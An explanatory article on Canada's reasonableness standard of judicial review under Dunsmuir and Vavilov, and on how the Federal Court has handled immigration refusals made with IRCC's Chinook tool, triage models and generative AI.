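# Canada's Reasonableness Test and Decisions Made by AI Systems

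## What does a Canadian court ask when it reviews a government decision?

Canadian officials and tribunals grant visas, cancel benefits, license professionals and revoke citizenship under powers created by federal or provincial statute. In judicial review, a judge checks whether such a decision was lawful, fair and reasonable, without deciding the matter afresh. For most decisions, the judge applies the reasonableness test, a deferential standard whose current form comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). *Vavilov* replaced the framework of *Dunsmuir v. New Brunswick* (2008) but kept its emphasis on justification, transparency and intelligibility.

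Government departments now use software, some of it built on artificial intelligence, for parts of their decision-making. Canadian courts have no separate standard for reviewing the resulting decisions. If an official uses a scoring model and refuses a permit, the applicant goes to the same court and argues under the same test as if the official had worked unaided. Judges developed that test around human officials who write down the reasons for their decisions.

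### Who applies, and what a judge can do

The applicant is normally the person whom the decision directly affects. Challenges to federal decisions go to the Federal Court or, for certain tribunals, to the Federal Court of Appeal, and challenges to provincial decisions go to the courts of the province. Immigration applicants first need the Federal Court's permission, called leave, and many cases end at that stage. An applicant who gets a hearing must show that the decision is unreasonable.

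A judge who agrees with the applicant will usually quash (cancel) the decision and send the file back for the agency to decide again. The agency may then refuse the applicant a second time, with better reasons. Judges send the file back because the legislature gave the choice to the agency, and a judge who simply granted a visa, for example, would be exercising a power that no statute gave to judges. The Court in *Vavilov* accepted exceptions, chiefly where only one outcome is open and a second round would serve no useful purpose.

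Correctness review is stricter than reasonableness review. Suppose an official reads a statute as excluding anyone who has spent more than a year abroad. Under correctness review, the judge reads the statute for herself and replaces the official's reading with her own if she disagrees. Under reasonableness review, she starts from the official's explanation and asks whether it justifies his reading, so she may have to uphold a reading she would not have chosen.

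Procedural fairness concerns how the official reached the decision. The court asks whether the applicant had notice, a chance to answer, and an unbiased decision-maker. If the official relied on travel records that the applicant never had a chance to dispute, the process was unfair even if the result was sensible. Fairness also determines whether the official must give the applicant reasons, and the leading case on that point is *Baker v. Canada* (1999).

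Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had supported herself in Canada for years as a live-in domestic worker and had four Canadian-born children. She asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, and the immigration department refused in a letter that gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent a junior officer's notes. The Supreme Court held that fairness required reasons because the decision was so important to her, and it accepted the notes as those reasons. The notes relied on irrelevant stereotypes and overlooked relevant evidence, so the Court found a reasonable apprehension of bias.

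*Baker* requires reasons for only some decisions. The Supreme Court of Canada restated in *Vavilov* that what fairness requires depends on the nature of the decision and of the process, the statutory scheme, the importance of the decision to the person, that person's legitimate expectations, and the agency's own choices of procedure. The list is not exhaustive. Written reasons tend to be necessary where the people affected have a right to take part, where a refusal would seriously affect someone, or where a statute provides an appeal. *Baker* also established that reasons need not come in a formal document. File notes can count, and courts often treat them as reasons.

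### Dunsmuir's test

David Dunsmuir was a lawyer in New Brunswick's Department of Justice who held his office "at pleasure", so the province could dismiss him without alleging misconduct. His employer extended his probation twice and reprimanded him three times. While preparing for a meeting about his performance, the employer concluded that he was not right for the job, and the next day Dunsmuir's lawyer received a termination letter offering four months' pay in place of notice. Dunsmuir filed a grievance. The adjudicator read the province's labour statute as allowing him to examine the reasons for the dismissal. The adjudicator made no finding on whether there was cause, but he held that the province had denied Dunsmuir a fair process and ordered it to take him back.

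In *Dunsmuir v. New Brunswick* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada reduced the standards of review from three to two. Judges had been choosing among correctness and two grades of reasonableness, one more forgiving than the other. The majority thought the two grades did not really differ in practice, so it merged them. It then applied the merged standard and found the adjudicator's ruling unreasonable. Dunsmuir was employed under a contract, and ordinary contract law let the province dismiss him with reasonable notice and without giving cause. The adjudicator's reading of the statute would have taken that right away, which the Court held was outside the range of acceptable outcomes. The Court also held that, because of the contract, the province did not owe Dunsmuir a separate public-law duty of fairness.

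Lawyers still quote paragraph 47 of the judgment. It describes reasonableness as mostly a matter of "justification, transparency and intelligibility within the decision-making process". It adds a second concern, whether the result falls among the "possible, acceptable outcomes which are defensible" on the facts and the law. The Court did not define the three nouns separately, and judges tend to cite them as a set, but what the Court later wrote in *Vavilov* helps distinguish them.

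Justification means that the decision-maker gave grounds that support the result. A defence that a lawyer could construct afterwards cannot replace those grounds. Under *Vavilov*, "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the decision to the people affected.

Transparency means that the people affected by a decision can see the grounds for it. An agency cannot send someone an empty explanation and later defend its decision with internal records that the person never had.

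Reasons are intelligible when a reader can follow them from the evidence to the conclusion without a gap at a point that matters. Reasons that only repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and state a result rarely pass, because they leave out the official's reasoning.

A range of outcomes can be reasonable because many legal questions have more than one acceptable answer. A disciplinary tribunal could reasonably suspend a nurse for two months or for four, while a lifetime ban for the same lapse might be unreasonable. The width of the range depends heavily on the statute. A power to act "in the public interest" gives the decision-maker much more room than a tightly worded definition, which may leave almost none.

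These two concerns, with reasons and with outcomes, can conflict when a defensible result rests on poor reasons. *Deference and Reasonableness Since Dunsmuir*, a law journal article on the case, found "mixed messages" in the Court's account of reasonableness review. Three years after *Dunsmuir*, the Court seemed to lean towards upholding the result.

*Newfoundland Nurses* (2011) arose from a labour arbitration about whether nurses who moved from casual to permanent jobs could count their casual service towards vacation benefits. The arbitrator said no, and the union complained that the reasons were inadequate. The Court held that inadequate reasons alone are not a ground for quashing a decision. According to the law firm Harper Grey, the reasons sufficed because a judge could understand why the arbitrator had decided as they did and could tell whether the conclusion fell within the acceptable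 range. The Court added that a judge who finds the reasons inadequate should first try to supplement them from the record, meaning the documents that were before the decision-maker.

That was sensible when a busy arbitrator had left out an obvious step. But it also let government lawyers ask judges to piece together from the file an explanation that the official had never given. In *Komolafe*, a 2013 immigration case, Justice Rennie of the Federal Court objected that *Newfoundland Nurses* lets judges "connect the dots on the page" where the lines are easy to draw, but does not let them guess what the tribunal might have been thinking. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court adopted his remarks.

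### What Vavilov changed

The first change is to how a judge chooses the standard of review. Under *Dunsmuir*, the parties could spend much of a hearing arguing over which standard applied, and the decision-maker's expertise was one of the factors. The Supreme Court of Canada replaced that inquiry with a presumption that reasonableness applies to every aspect of every decision unless a listed exception displaces it. Expertise no longer affects the choice of standard, though judges still consider it when they read the reasons. The presumption now rests on the legislature's decision to give the power to an agency.

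The legislature can displace the presumption of reasonableness review by naming a different standard in the statute or by providing an appeal to a court. On such an appeal, the judge reviews questions of law for correctness and questions of fact for "palpable and overriding error", roughly an obvious mistake that affects the result. Correctness also applies to constitutional questions, general questions of law that matter to the legal system as a whole, and disputes over the boundaries between agencies' powers. In 2022 the Supreme Court added a category for legal questions that a statute lets both courts and an agency decide at first instance. The Court has left the list open but described any new addition as exceptional.

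The second change concerns how the judge applies the reasonableness standard. She starts with the reasons and tries to understand how the decision-maker reached the result, rather than working out her own answer first and measuring the decision against it. She also does not map the range of possible outcomes, so that part of *Dunsmuir* survives more as a description of reasonable decisions than as a step in the method. She reads the reasons together with the evidence, the parties' submissions, public guidelines and the agency's earlier decisions, any of which may explain a passage that seems incomplete. Officials do not have to write like judges, and a minor misstep will not make a decision unreasonable.

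As a rule, a reviewing judge may no longer write the missing reasons herself. If the explanation has a fundamental gap that the record does not fill, the decision ordinarily fails review, even if a different explanation might have supported the same result. The Court did not overrule *Newfoundland Nurses*, but it said that it was a mistake to read the case as permission to ignore the decision-maker's actual rationale. In *The Vavilov Framework II*, published on Administrative Law Matters, the administrative law scholar Paul Daly points out that the majority also limited *Alberta Teachers*, another 2011 ruling favourable to implied reasons, to its facts. In that case, everyone accepted that the decision-maker would have given a known set of reasons if asked.

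*Vavilov* then describes two kinds of flaw that can make a decision unreasonable, though judges need not sort every problem into one or the other. The first is faulty logic. The conclusion may not follow from the analysis, or the reasoning may be circular, rest on a false choice or an absurd premise, or skip a critical step. Judges should ask whether the reasoning "adds up", and the Court warned them against a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error".

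The other kind of flaw is a result that the facts and the law cannot support. An official can reason impeccably from a misreading of the file. Here the judge looks at what the Court calls constraints, meaning the features of the case that limit what the official could reasonably decide. The Court named these, and said that they are not a checklist:

- The statute that grants the power. A decision has to serve the statute's purposes and respect any definitions or formulas in it.
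- Other law, including precedent and sometimes international treaties. A tribunal that has to decide whether someone's act would be a crime in Canada cannot read the criminal law differently from the criminal courts.
- The ordinary method of reading statutes, by text, context and purpose. An official who picks the desired outcome and then "reverse-engineers" a reading to reach it has not interpreted anything.
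- The evidence. Judges will not reweigh it except in exceptional circumstances, but a decision is in danger if the official fundamentally misunderstood the evidence or failed to account for it.
- The parties' submissions. The official can leave side arguments unanswered, but has to grapple with the central ones.
- The agency's past practice and decisions, from which an official may depart with an explanation.
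- The effect on the person concerned.

How much an official must explain depends partly on how seriously the decision affects the person. When a decision threatens someone's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the reasons must reflect the stakes and explain why such a harsh result best carries out what the legislature intended. The standard stays the same. The court still asks whether the official has justified the decision to this person, but a two-line explanation that may be enough for a parking permit would be inadequate for a deportation. *Vavilov* gives an example from immigration law: a tribunal with an equitable power to halt someone's removal from Canada should consider the hardship that the person would face abroad.

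Many decisions come without formal reasons, which the law does not always require. When a town council votes to pass a bylaw, for example, a court has to look for the rationale in the debate and related policy documents. These may also reveal an improper motive. If neither the record nor the context explains the decision, the court still tests it against the legal and factual constraints, but must focus more on the outcome. In a case involving Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, the Federal Court of Appeal has since had to work out how to apply a method that starts from reasons when nobody wrote any. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault discusses the ruling in a commentary titled *Back to reasons first*.

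Justices Abella and Karakatsanis agreed that reasonableness should be the presumptive standard. But according to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, they thought the majority's new framework gave judges too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. Alexander Vavilov's case is a fair test of that concern.

### Vavilov's case, step by step

Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to parents who worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service and were posing as Canadians under assumed names. He did not know this and thought of himself as Canadian. In 2010 the United States arrested his parents, who pleaded guilty to charges connected with their espionage and returned to Russia. Vavilov then had trouble renewing his Canadian passport. He obtained a certificate of citizenship in 2013, but the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled it the following year.

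A person born in Canada is normally a citizen. Section 3(2)(a) of the *Citizenship Act* makes an exception if either parent was, at the time of the birth, a foreign diplomat, a consul or some "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". The Registrar decided that two undercover agents were employees of Russia in Canada and that their son had therefore never been a citizen.

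A reviewing judge must first decide which standard of review applies. Here the presumption of reasonableness held because the Registrar was interpreting the statute she administered, the legislature had provided no appeal and prescribed no other standard, and the meaning of this exception was not a constitutional question or one of central importance to the whole legal system.

The court next examines the reasons for the decision. The Registrar's letter to Vavilov was short, and the real explanation was in a report by an analyst in her department, which the Court read as the reasons for her decision. The analyst argued, roughly, that because the exception names diplomatic and consular officers and then adds other representatives and employees, the added words must cover someone who is not a diplomat. A spy paid by a foreign government is its employee, the analyst reasoned, so the exception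 covers the spy's child.

As a piece of internal logic this hangs together. The trouble appeared when the Court set the reading against the constraints.

One constraint was the rest of the same section, where a neighbouring paragraph covers staff of international organisations who have diplomatic privileges and immunities "equivalent" to those of the people in paragraph (a). That comparison makes little sense unless the people in paragraph (a) have such privileges themselves, and Vavilov's parents had none. Another constraint was the purpose of the exception, which the Court drew from other legislation and from treaties on diplomatic relations. Canada does not give citizenship by birth to children whose families are immune from much of its law. Undercover agents have no such immunity, and the United States had prosecuted Vavilov's parents. The analyst also cited Federal Court decisions that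 tied the exception to diplomatic status, but did not adequately address their reasoning.

The Registrar's reading also meant that a foreign cook or gardener working at an embassy could have a child in Ottawa who was not Canadian. Vavilov had raised many of these points in his submissions before the decision. The Registrar's reasons left them unanswered, although the loss of citizenship is about as serious a consequence as an official can impose. The report contained little more than a brief review of the legislative history and the observation that the text did not rule out its interpretation.

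The Court therefore found the decision unreasonable. The usual remedy would have been to return the file to the Registrar, but the judges saw no point in that. Nobody disputed that Vavilov's parents had never held diplomatic privileges or immunities, and since the exception required them, the only possible conclusion was that he was a Canadian citizen.

The Registrar's error was as much a failure to justify the decision as a mistake of law, and the Court took care to present it that way. But the judges also reached a firm view of what section 3(2)(a) means, and correctness review would probably have led to the same result for Vavilov. This gives some support to the two minority judges' concern. The majority would reply that a judge settles on a single answer only after reading the official's reasons and finding that everything relevant points against the official's conclusion, and that courts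 should generally hesitate to go that far. Reasonableness and correctness review differ much more in disputes over facts or discretion, where several answers usually remain open.

### What the Court has done since

The Supreme Court did not apply the reasonableness standard again for almost four years, until *Mason v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Earl Mason had fired a gun during an argument in a bar, and his prosecution had ended because of delay. Seifeslam Dleiow faced allegations of violence against intimate partners and others. The government sought to have both men declared inadmissible to Canada on "security grounds", under a provision about acts of violence that might endanger people in Canada. It did not allege any connection to national security, and the Immigration Appeal Division thought that the provision did not require one.

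The Federal Court of Appeal had upheld that reading after first making its own survey of the statute's text, context and purpose. The Supreme Court rejected this step. Review has to start with the tribunal's reasons, because a judge who begins with her own view of the merits may slide into correctness review without noticing. The Court still quashed the decisions, because the tribunal had not addressed Mason's specific points about the statutory context and the breadth of its reading, even though deportation was at stake. The tribunal had also ignored Canada's treaty obligation not to return refugees to persecution, which the statute required it to respect. The only reasonable reading left required a link to national security.

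Justice Côté agreed with the result but would have reviewed the question for correctness. The statute lets the Federal Court certify a "serious question of general importance" for appeal. She thought such a question needs one right answer, because deference could leave people subject to interpretations that are reasonable but wrong. The majority declined to create a new exception. Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* recounts that commentators found the majority's own method somewhat awkward, because the Court had itself assessed international law constraints that nobody had argued before the tribunal. This looks rather like the independent analysis for which it had criticised the court below. Daly takes no side, but he is interested that both camps could argue from *Vavilov*, which he compares to a civil code for judicial review.

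For an ordinary applicant, the practical lesson of *Mason* is that a tribunal's reasons have to respond to an argument made clearly, in writing, before the decision. *Context, Reasonableness Review and Statutory Interpretation* (Administrative Law Matters, 2023) identifies, among other methodological points, a tribunal's need to grapple with the parties' submissions and the extent to which implied reasons can rescue a decision.

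In *Auer v. Auer* (2024), the Court extended *Vavilov*'s approach to cases challenging regulations. It decided *Pepa v. Canada* the following year. Dorinela Pepa left Albania at the age of 20 and entered Canada on a permanent resident visa. When she arrived, officials referred her for a hearing on whether she could stay, and her visa expired before the hearing took place. She received a removal order and tried to appeal under a provision that gives a right of appeal to a foreign national who "holds a permanent resident visa". The appeal tribunal reasoned that she no longer held one, which meant that the government's scheduling of a hearing could decide whether someone had a right of appeal.

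The Supreme Court found this unreasonable. Torys' *Supreme Court confirms that justification is key in administrative decision making* (2025) identifies three failures: the tribunal did not justify applying the precedents it relied on to Pepa's circumstances, did not justify its reading by the provision's text, context and purpose, and did not show that the reading best reflected the legislature's intention given what it meant for her. After *Pepa*, even an official who follows precedent must explain why it applies to the case at hand.

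*Pepa* left the presumption of reasonableness in place, as BLG's *Appeal right or appeal wrong?* (2025) notes, and the Court again found only one reasonable interpretation. York University's *Reasonable Findings, Questionable Remedies* (2025) criticizes the judgment's treatment of remedies. It argues that the case exposes divisions in how courts decide what to send back, and that the resulting uncertainty threatens predictability for agencies and applicants. Deciding what to send back is difficult because a court that has fixed a provision's meaning has settled the legal question, but the agency may still have to weigh facts and exercise discretion.

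### The kinds of system a court may meet

The decision-makers discussed so far have all been people. The software that governments use works in several ways, and the differences affect what a court will find when it looks for reasons. An application for a hardship benefit can serve as an example.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote. If income above a fixed limit disqualifies an applicant, the software compares her income with the limit, and anyone with access to the rule can check the result by hand. A predictive model learns from past data. It might compare the application with thousands of old files and score how likely it is that the applicant has misreported income, although no person wrote down the combination of factors behind that score. A language model generates text. It could summarise the applicant's letters for an official or draft the paragraph explaining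 why she was unsuccessful. One department may well use all three on the same file.

Decisions also differ in who makes the final choice. In an assisted decision, a human official decides after software has sorted, scored, summarised or drafted material. In an automated decision, the system issues the result and nobody exercises judgment on the individual file. The two are harder to tell apart in practice when an official approves two hundred recommendations in a morning.

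## How have Canadian courts treated decisions made with software?

Most Canadian rulings on software in government decisions concern Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal department that decides applications for visas, study permits, work permits and permanent residence. The four central rulings, which the Federal Court issued between March and June 2023, are all about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that IRCC does not regard as AI.

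### What the immigration department uses

Officers decide study permit applications using IRCC's database, the Global Case Management System, which spreads each application over several screens. Chinook gathers the same information into one Excel view. IRCC piloted it in 2018 and launched it in 2019, according to Mondaq's *Aye Aye to AI*. In *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), IRCC told a parliamentary committee that the tool has separate modules for managing files and for the steps before and after a decision. Another module shows "indicators", which are keywords entered by experienced officers. Some warn colleagues about a trend, and others mark applications that may need a quick answer, such as one for a trip to a wedding. IRCC does not release the keywords that relate to investigations and risk profiles because it fears they would help people commit fraud.

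The immigration lawyers Karas and Asadi (2026) note in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that officers also use Chinook to prepare reasons more efficiently. Many refusals contain the same stock sentences, which at least one judge has attributed to the software.

In December 2020 IRCC studied a sample of its overseas offices and found that Chinook had made them 18 to 30 per cent more efficient. IRCC attributes the gain to fewer delays from slow systems and a shorter review time per application, and maintains that officers review applications as thoroughly as before. This is possible if officers used to spend much of their day waiting for screens to load, but we cannot tell from the efficiency figure whether they also read less.

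IRCC says Chinook is not AI. It told the committee that the tool contains no decision-making algorithm and does not make or recommend decisions. By that description, Chinook is closer to a form with stock phrases than to a predictive model.

The models that sort visa applications are AI, although IRCC usually calls them "advanced analytics". In *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament who had asked about the department's assessed systems, IRCC entered "Yes" under "Uses Artificial Intelligence?" for the model that handles spouses already in Canada. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, machine learning finds patterns in officers' decisions on past applications, and the department uses the results to write "if-then" rules that run on new applications. These systems therefore combine two of the types described earlier, because they process applications with fixed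 rules, as a rule-based system does, but some of those rules come from a model that learned from past decisions.

IRCC first used this kind of sorting for visitor visas. It began with online applications from China and India in 2018 and added a model for the rest of the world in January 2022. The models sort applications by complexity. As an example of a routine application, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives one from a person Canada has approved to visit within the past ten years. For some routine applications, the system approves eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the visa requirements. An officer then checks admissibility (broadly, whether something like a criminal record bars the person) and makes the final decision. Officers assess all other applications entirely themselves. IRCC uses similar models for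 spouses, partners and visitors who want to extend their stay. It reports that this kind of automation has assessed more than seven million applications.

IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, repeats the department's position that none of its tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. It adds that IRCC trains officers not to read anything into the absence of an automatic approval. Officers would need this training only if they could tell which files the model did not approve automatically. The immigration lawyer Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, objects that sorting applications is already a step in the decision. Prehar reproduces a chart, which a lawyer obtained through an access-to-information request, that divides applications into low, medium and high complexity. Applicants do not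 know what determines their group.

The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, a separate system dating from 2023, uses machine learning to look for risk patterns in cases where officers have confirmed an abuse, such as a forged document. IRCC uses those patterns to choose new applications for extra checks. It says the tool's outputs do not go directly to the officers who decide individual files.

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programs, the electronic travel authorization and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians, in which a system gives some applicants final approval with no officer involved. Officers wrote all the rules for both, so these are automated decisions without AI. Applicants approved this way have no reason to sue.

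| Tool | What it does | Is it AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinook | Displays file data, shows officers' keywords, helps officers prepare reasons | No, according to IRCC |
| Visitor and spousal models | Sort applications and approve eligibility in routine ones | Yes, machine learning supplies some of the rules |
| Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | Finds risk patterns in past cases | Yes |
| Study permit triage | Assigns files to officers | No, officers wrote the rules |
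| Electronic travel authorization | Gives some travellers final approval | No, officers wrote the rules |
| IRCC Assistant | Edits, summarises and analyses text for staff | Yes, it works like ChatGPT |

Moosapeta and Shank (2026) reported in *Canada's immigration department has published its first-ever AI strategy* that IRCC published the strategy on 24 February 2026. The strategy divides uses of AI into three groups. "Everyday" uses are administrative tasks that the department considers low-risk and outside the decision-making process. "Program" uses inform decision-makers by spotting anomalies, matching data, making assessments or recommending options, though never a refusal. The third group is experimental uses, none of which IRCC currently plans to adopt. The strategy also rules out "black box" models for decisions on applications, on the ground that applicants are entitled to a meaningful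 explanation.

The "everyday" group questionably includes triaging applications and creating summaries. If an officer reads a summary instead of a six-page letter, whatever the summary left out doesn't influence the decision.

IRCC's position on generative AI is also unclear. The minister's briefing, dated 12 February 2026, states that IRCC does not allow tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications". The same document lists generative AI for creating summaries among the technologies in use and announces the IRCC Assistant, an internal chatbot for writing and analysis. According to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the department refused permanent residence that month to Kémy Adé, a health scientist, in a letter disclosing that generative AI had supported the processing of her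 application.

### Haghshenas and Raja: objections to the tool

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, wanted to start a business in British Columbia installing and servicing elevators and escalators. In October 2021 he applied for a work permit in a category for entrepreneurs whose work would bring Canada a significant benefit. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application five months later.

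The Federal Court's *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) reproduces the officer's notes, which criticise the business plan. The plan forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 with no evidence of potential clients. It included rent for an office but not for a warehouse, and Haghshenas had not shown that the company had registered as a licensed contractor. The officer was not satisfied that the business would benefit Canada significantly or that Haghshenas would leave when his permit ran out.

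Haghshenas argued that the process was unfair because the officer had used artificial intelligence, by which he meant Chinook, to help reach the decision. He also argued that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input and how this affected outcomes.

Justice Henry Brown rejected both. The evidence was that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. Brown accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", but this did not matter to him because a reviewing court looks at the record and the decision and applies *Vavilov* "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". To do anything else "would elevate process over substance". Later in the judgment he called the use of AI "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision and because judicial review deals with whether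 a decision is fair and reasonable. He then upheld the refusal on its merits because the officer was entitled to find the revenue forecast speculative.

IRCC has used this ruling awkwardly, accepting the judge's conclusion but disputing his description of Chinook. In its briefing to the parliamentary committee, IRCC complains that several judgments had linked Chinook to AI despite the department's public statements, then relies on *Haghshenas* for the proposition that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant. Prehar suggests that the judge's description got into the judgment because nobody had briefed the Court on how Chinook works and the government's lawyers had not rebutted Haghshenas's account of it.

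Haghshenas's lawyer had argued a very similar case four weeks earlier. The applicant, Afzal Raja, aged 67, had owned a Pakistani restaurant in the Iranian city of Abadan for about thirty years and planned to open another in Georgina, Ontario, with seven full-time employees. The officer who refused his work permit noted that he had no premises yet, that Georgina was a small community of about 45,000 people, and that his sales forecast might be unrealistic given the competition and staffing costs.

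In *Raja v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a Federal Court case, Raja argued that nobody had properly assessed his application because the Chinook software lets officers extract data on many applications at once and generate notes in "a fraction of the time" a normal review would take. Justice Shirzad Ahmed replied that Raja was free to show how the tool had made the process unfair in his own case but had offered no evidence of it. Ahmed added that Chinook is not intended to assess evidence or make decisions, and that Raja had produced nothing to counter this.

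The officer had made at least one factual mistake. The notes said that Raja was not listed among his company's directors, but he was. Ahmed treated this as a minor error that did not undermine the refusal as a whole. Raja might have used it to argue that the officer had relied on an incomplete display of the file, but the judgment mentions no such argument.

Both men also complained that their refusal letters came without the officer's notes. The judges answered that the law does not require the notes to be sent with the letter and that an applicant can ask for them. The department now includes the notes with the refusal letter, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025).

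### Safarian and Khosravi: objections to the reasons

Farshid Safarian, a 32-year-old Iranian industrial engineer, wanted to take an MBA at University Canada West. His employer had promised to promote him when he graduated. The officer refused the study permit mainly because his earlier degree was in a different field, he had held the same job for seven years, and the employer's letter mentioned a promotion but no raise. The officer's notes also described him as "single, mobile, not well established and has no dependents".

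In *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court quashed a study permit refusal. He heard the case on 1 June 2023 and gave his eight-paragraph decision the next day. He wrote that the officer's notes were largely boilerplate that judges see repeatedly in study permit cases, and that it appeared to come from the Chinook software. He did not object to boilerplate as such. But because a stock sentence may be reasonable on one file and unreasonable on another, the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts of the particular case.

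Grammond found the officer's reasons "devoid of logic". People often take an MBA after a first degree in another subject and some years of work. A letter offering a promotion can count even if it doesn't mention the salary. He thought that the officer, in citing the seven years in one job, was in effect asking "why study further if you already have a job".

At the hearing, the government's lawyer made a better argument, that the promised promotion might not be a promotion because the duties in Safarian's CV matched those in his employer's letter almost word for word. Grammond refused to consider this as a ground for the decision, because the officer's notes did not mention it and the letter could be read another way. This is *Vavilov*'s rule against supplying missing reasons. The rule is important when software produces stock text, because if an officer has a sound, specific ground for refusing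 but gives a generic sentence instead, the government cannot raise the specific ground later.

Five days after *Safarian*, Grammond decided a similar case. Kimia Khosravi had trained as an engineer, worked in the oil and gas industry and earned an MBA. She then became interested in tourism, worked part-time as a guide and eventually gave up engineering. She applied for a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management at Niagara College because she planned to build and run a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. The officer refused her in three stock sentences: her previous studies were at a higher level, the program looked redundant, and it was not worth the cost.

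In the Federal Court's *Khosravi v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Grammond tested each sentence of the officer's reasons against the applicant's study plan. He reasoned that a step down in academic level makes sense for someone changing careers. Guiding tourists is different from running a hotel, so an officer who thought the diploma redundant had to explain why, "perhaps in one sentence". The officer's point about cost depended on the other two. Grammond inferred that the officer had picked out a few facts and then produced the reasons by "ticking boxes", and so had missed the main purpose of the application.

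The file showed that the officer had processed the application with Chinook 3+, a later version of the tool. Grammond said he did not know whether the tool had caused the problem. But he added that officers who use such tools must still consider an application fully, and that if a tool gives an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision "may well be unreasonable". He quashed the refusal and also the refusal of a work permit for Khosravi's husband.

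### Why two applicants won and two lost

Haghshenas and Raja asked the Court to distrust the software, whereas Safarian and Khosravi succeeded because what the officers wrote did not match the contents of their files. Grammond could see this mismatch without knowing how Chinook works. The notes also differed in how specific they were. The officers in the first two cases wrote about warehouse space and the size of Georgina, whatever the software had shown them, while most of the sentences about Safarian and Khosravi could have appeared in thousands of student files.

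Later rulings fit the same pattern. In *Ana Karen Juarez Lopez v The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, a study permit applicant who filed her case in 2025 argued that Chinook 3+ had swayed the officer. The Federal Court dismissed her application because the evidence did not show that the tool had "unduly influenced" the officer or that the officer "did not really make the decision". Justice Grammond decided this case as well as the two earlier successful ones, so hostility to Chinook does not alone explain those successes. In *Mehrara* (2024), a different judge set aside a study permit refusal that ignored detailed evidence, without finding that Chinook had caused the error, as Karas and Asadi recount. In *AI and accountability*, Karas (2026) also concludes from the cases that broad attacks on automation have generally failed, while challenges to specific deficiencies in an officer's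 reasoning have done better.

These few cases may not be representative. Many applicants who challenged Chinook settled before getting a ruling, according to Prehar, who believes that the government chose to fight *Haghshenas* as a test case. If so, the published rulings over-represent the challenges that the government expected to defeat. However, the finding that officers often ignore evidence has support beyond these cases. In a law firm's paper, *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada*, Trecroce (2025) reports that courts often set refusals aside because officers did not engage with key evidence or reason coherently. Trecroce also blames Chinook for undermining individual assessment, but that is harder to establish, since officers can ignore evidence without software.

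This approach helps an applicant because she can win by showing that the reasons do not answer her evidence, without proving anything about a program she has never seen. But a refusal that the program influenced can still stand if the reasons fit the file. Suppose a keyword makes an officer suspicious of an application he would otherwise have approved, and he then writes three specific, defensible sentences about the business plan. A judge who reads only those sentences will uphold the refusal. Under *Raja*, the applicant could still attack the tool's influence as unfair, but she would need evidence of it, and Karas points out that applicants often cannot get the information that would provide it.

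An applicant who wins may also have the new decision made with the same software. In both *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, the judge sent the file to a different officer, and neither order limits the tools that officer may use.

### Triage models and generative AI

No Canadian court appears to have ruled yet on a government decision in which predictive triage or generative AI was the point in dispute. Every immigration refusal that Karas and Asadi discuss in their July 2026 survey involves Chinook. The closest case is *Mehrara*, where the applicants raised the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. According to a commentary from CILA, an association of immigration lawyers, the Court accepted that they had presented evidence of legitimate concerns about the tool's potential to mine applicants' data, but found too little to connect those concerns with the refusal.

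The four 2023 cases probably did not involve a learned triage model. IRCC's list of tools includes only officer-written rules for sorting study permits and no learned model for entrepreneurs' work permits. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool came into use only in 2023, after officers had refused all four applicants.

The way IRCC has arranged its systems may partly explain the missing cases. The models approve eligibility and never refuse, so any applicant who ends up in court has been refused by an officer who gave reasons. Those reasons do not have to mention that a model placed the file in the complex group. If they don't, a lawyer reading them would see nothing about triage to challenge, and the judge would begin with the same reasons.

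Generative AI has come up in related disputes. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains that in 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on AI to draft it. The award cited non-existent authorities, which revealed the AI use. The law firm Fasken describes this as the first Canadian ruling on a decision-maker's use of AI, but the case concerned the rules for annulling an arbitration award, not the reasonableness of a government decision. *Hussein* (2025), which Karas discusses, was about a lawyer who filed invented authorities. In *Horvath*, in November 2026, the Federal Court set aside a refugee tribunal's decision that quoted a judgment nobody could find, though AI did not come up in the proceedings, according to Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*.

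### How far does "irrelevant" reach?

Karas calls *Haghshenas* the leading authority, but the judgment is narrower than the word "irrelevant" suggests. Brown's first reason for using that word was a finding of fact, that an officer had made the decision. That reason would not apply if the evidence in another case showed that software had produced a refusal and nobody had considered the file. Karas and Asadi also read the case narrowly, as holding only that a general objection to Chinook is not enough.

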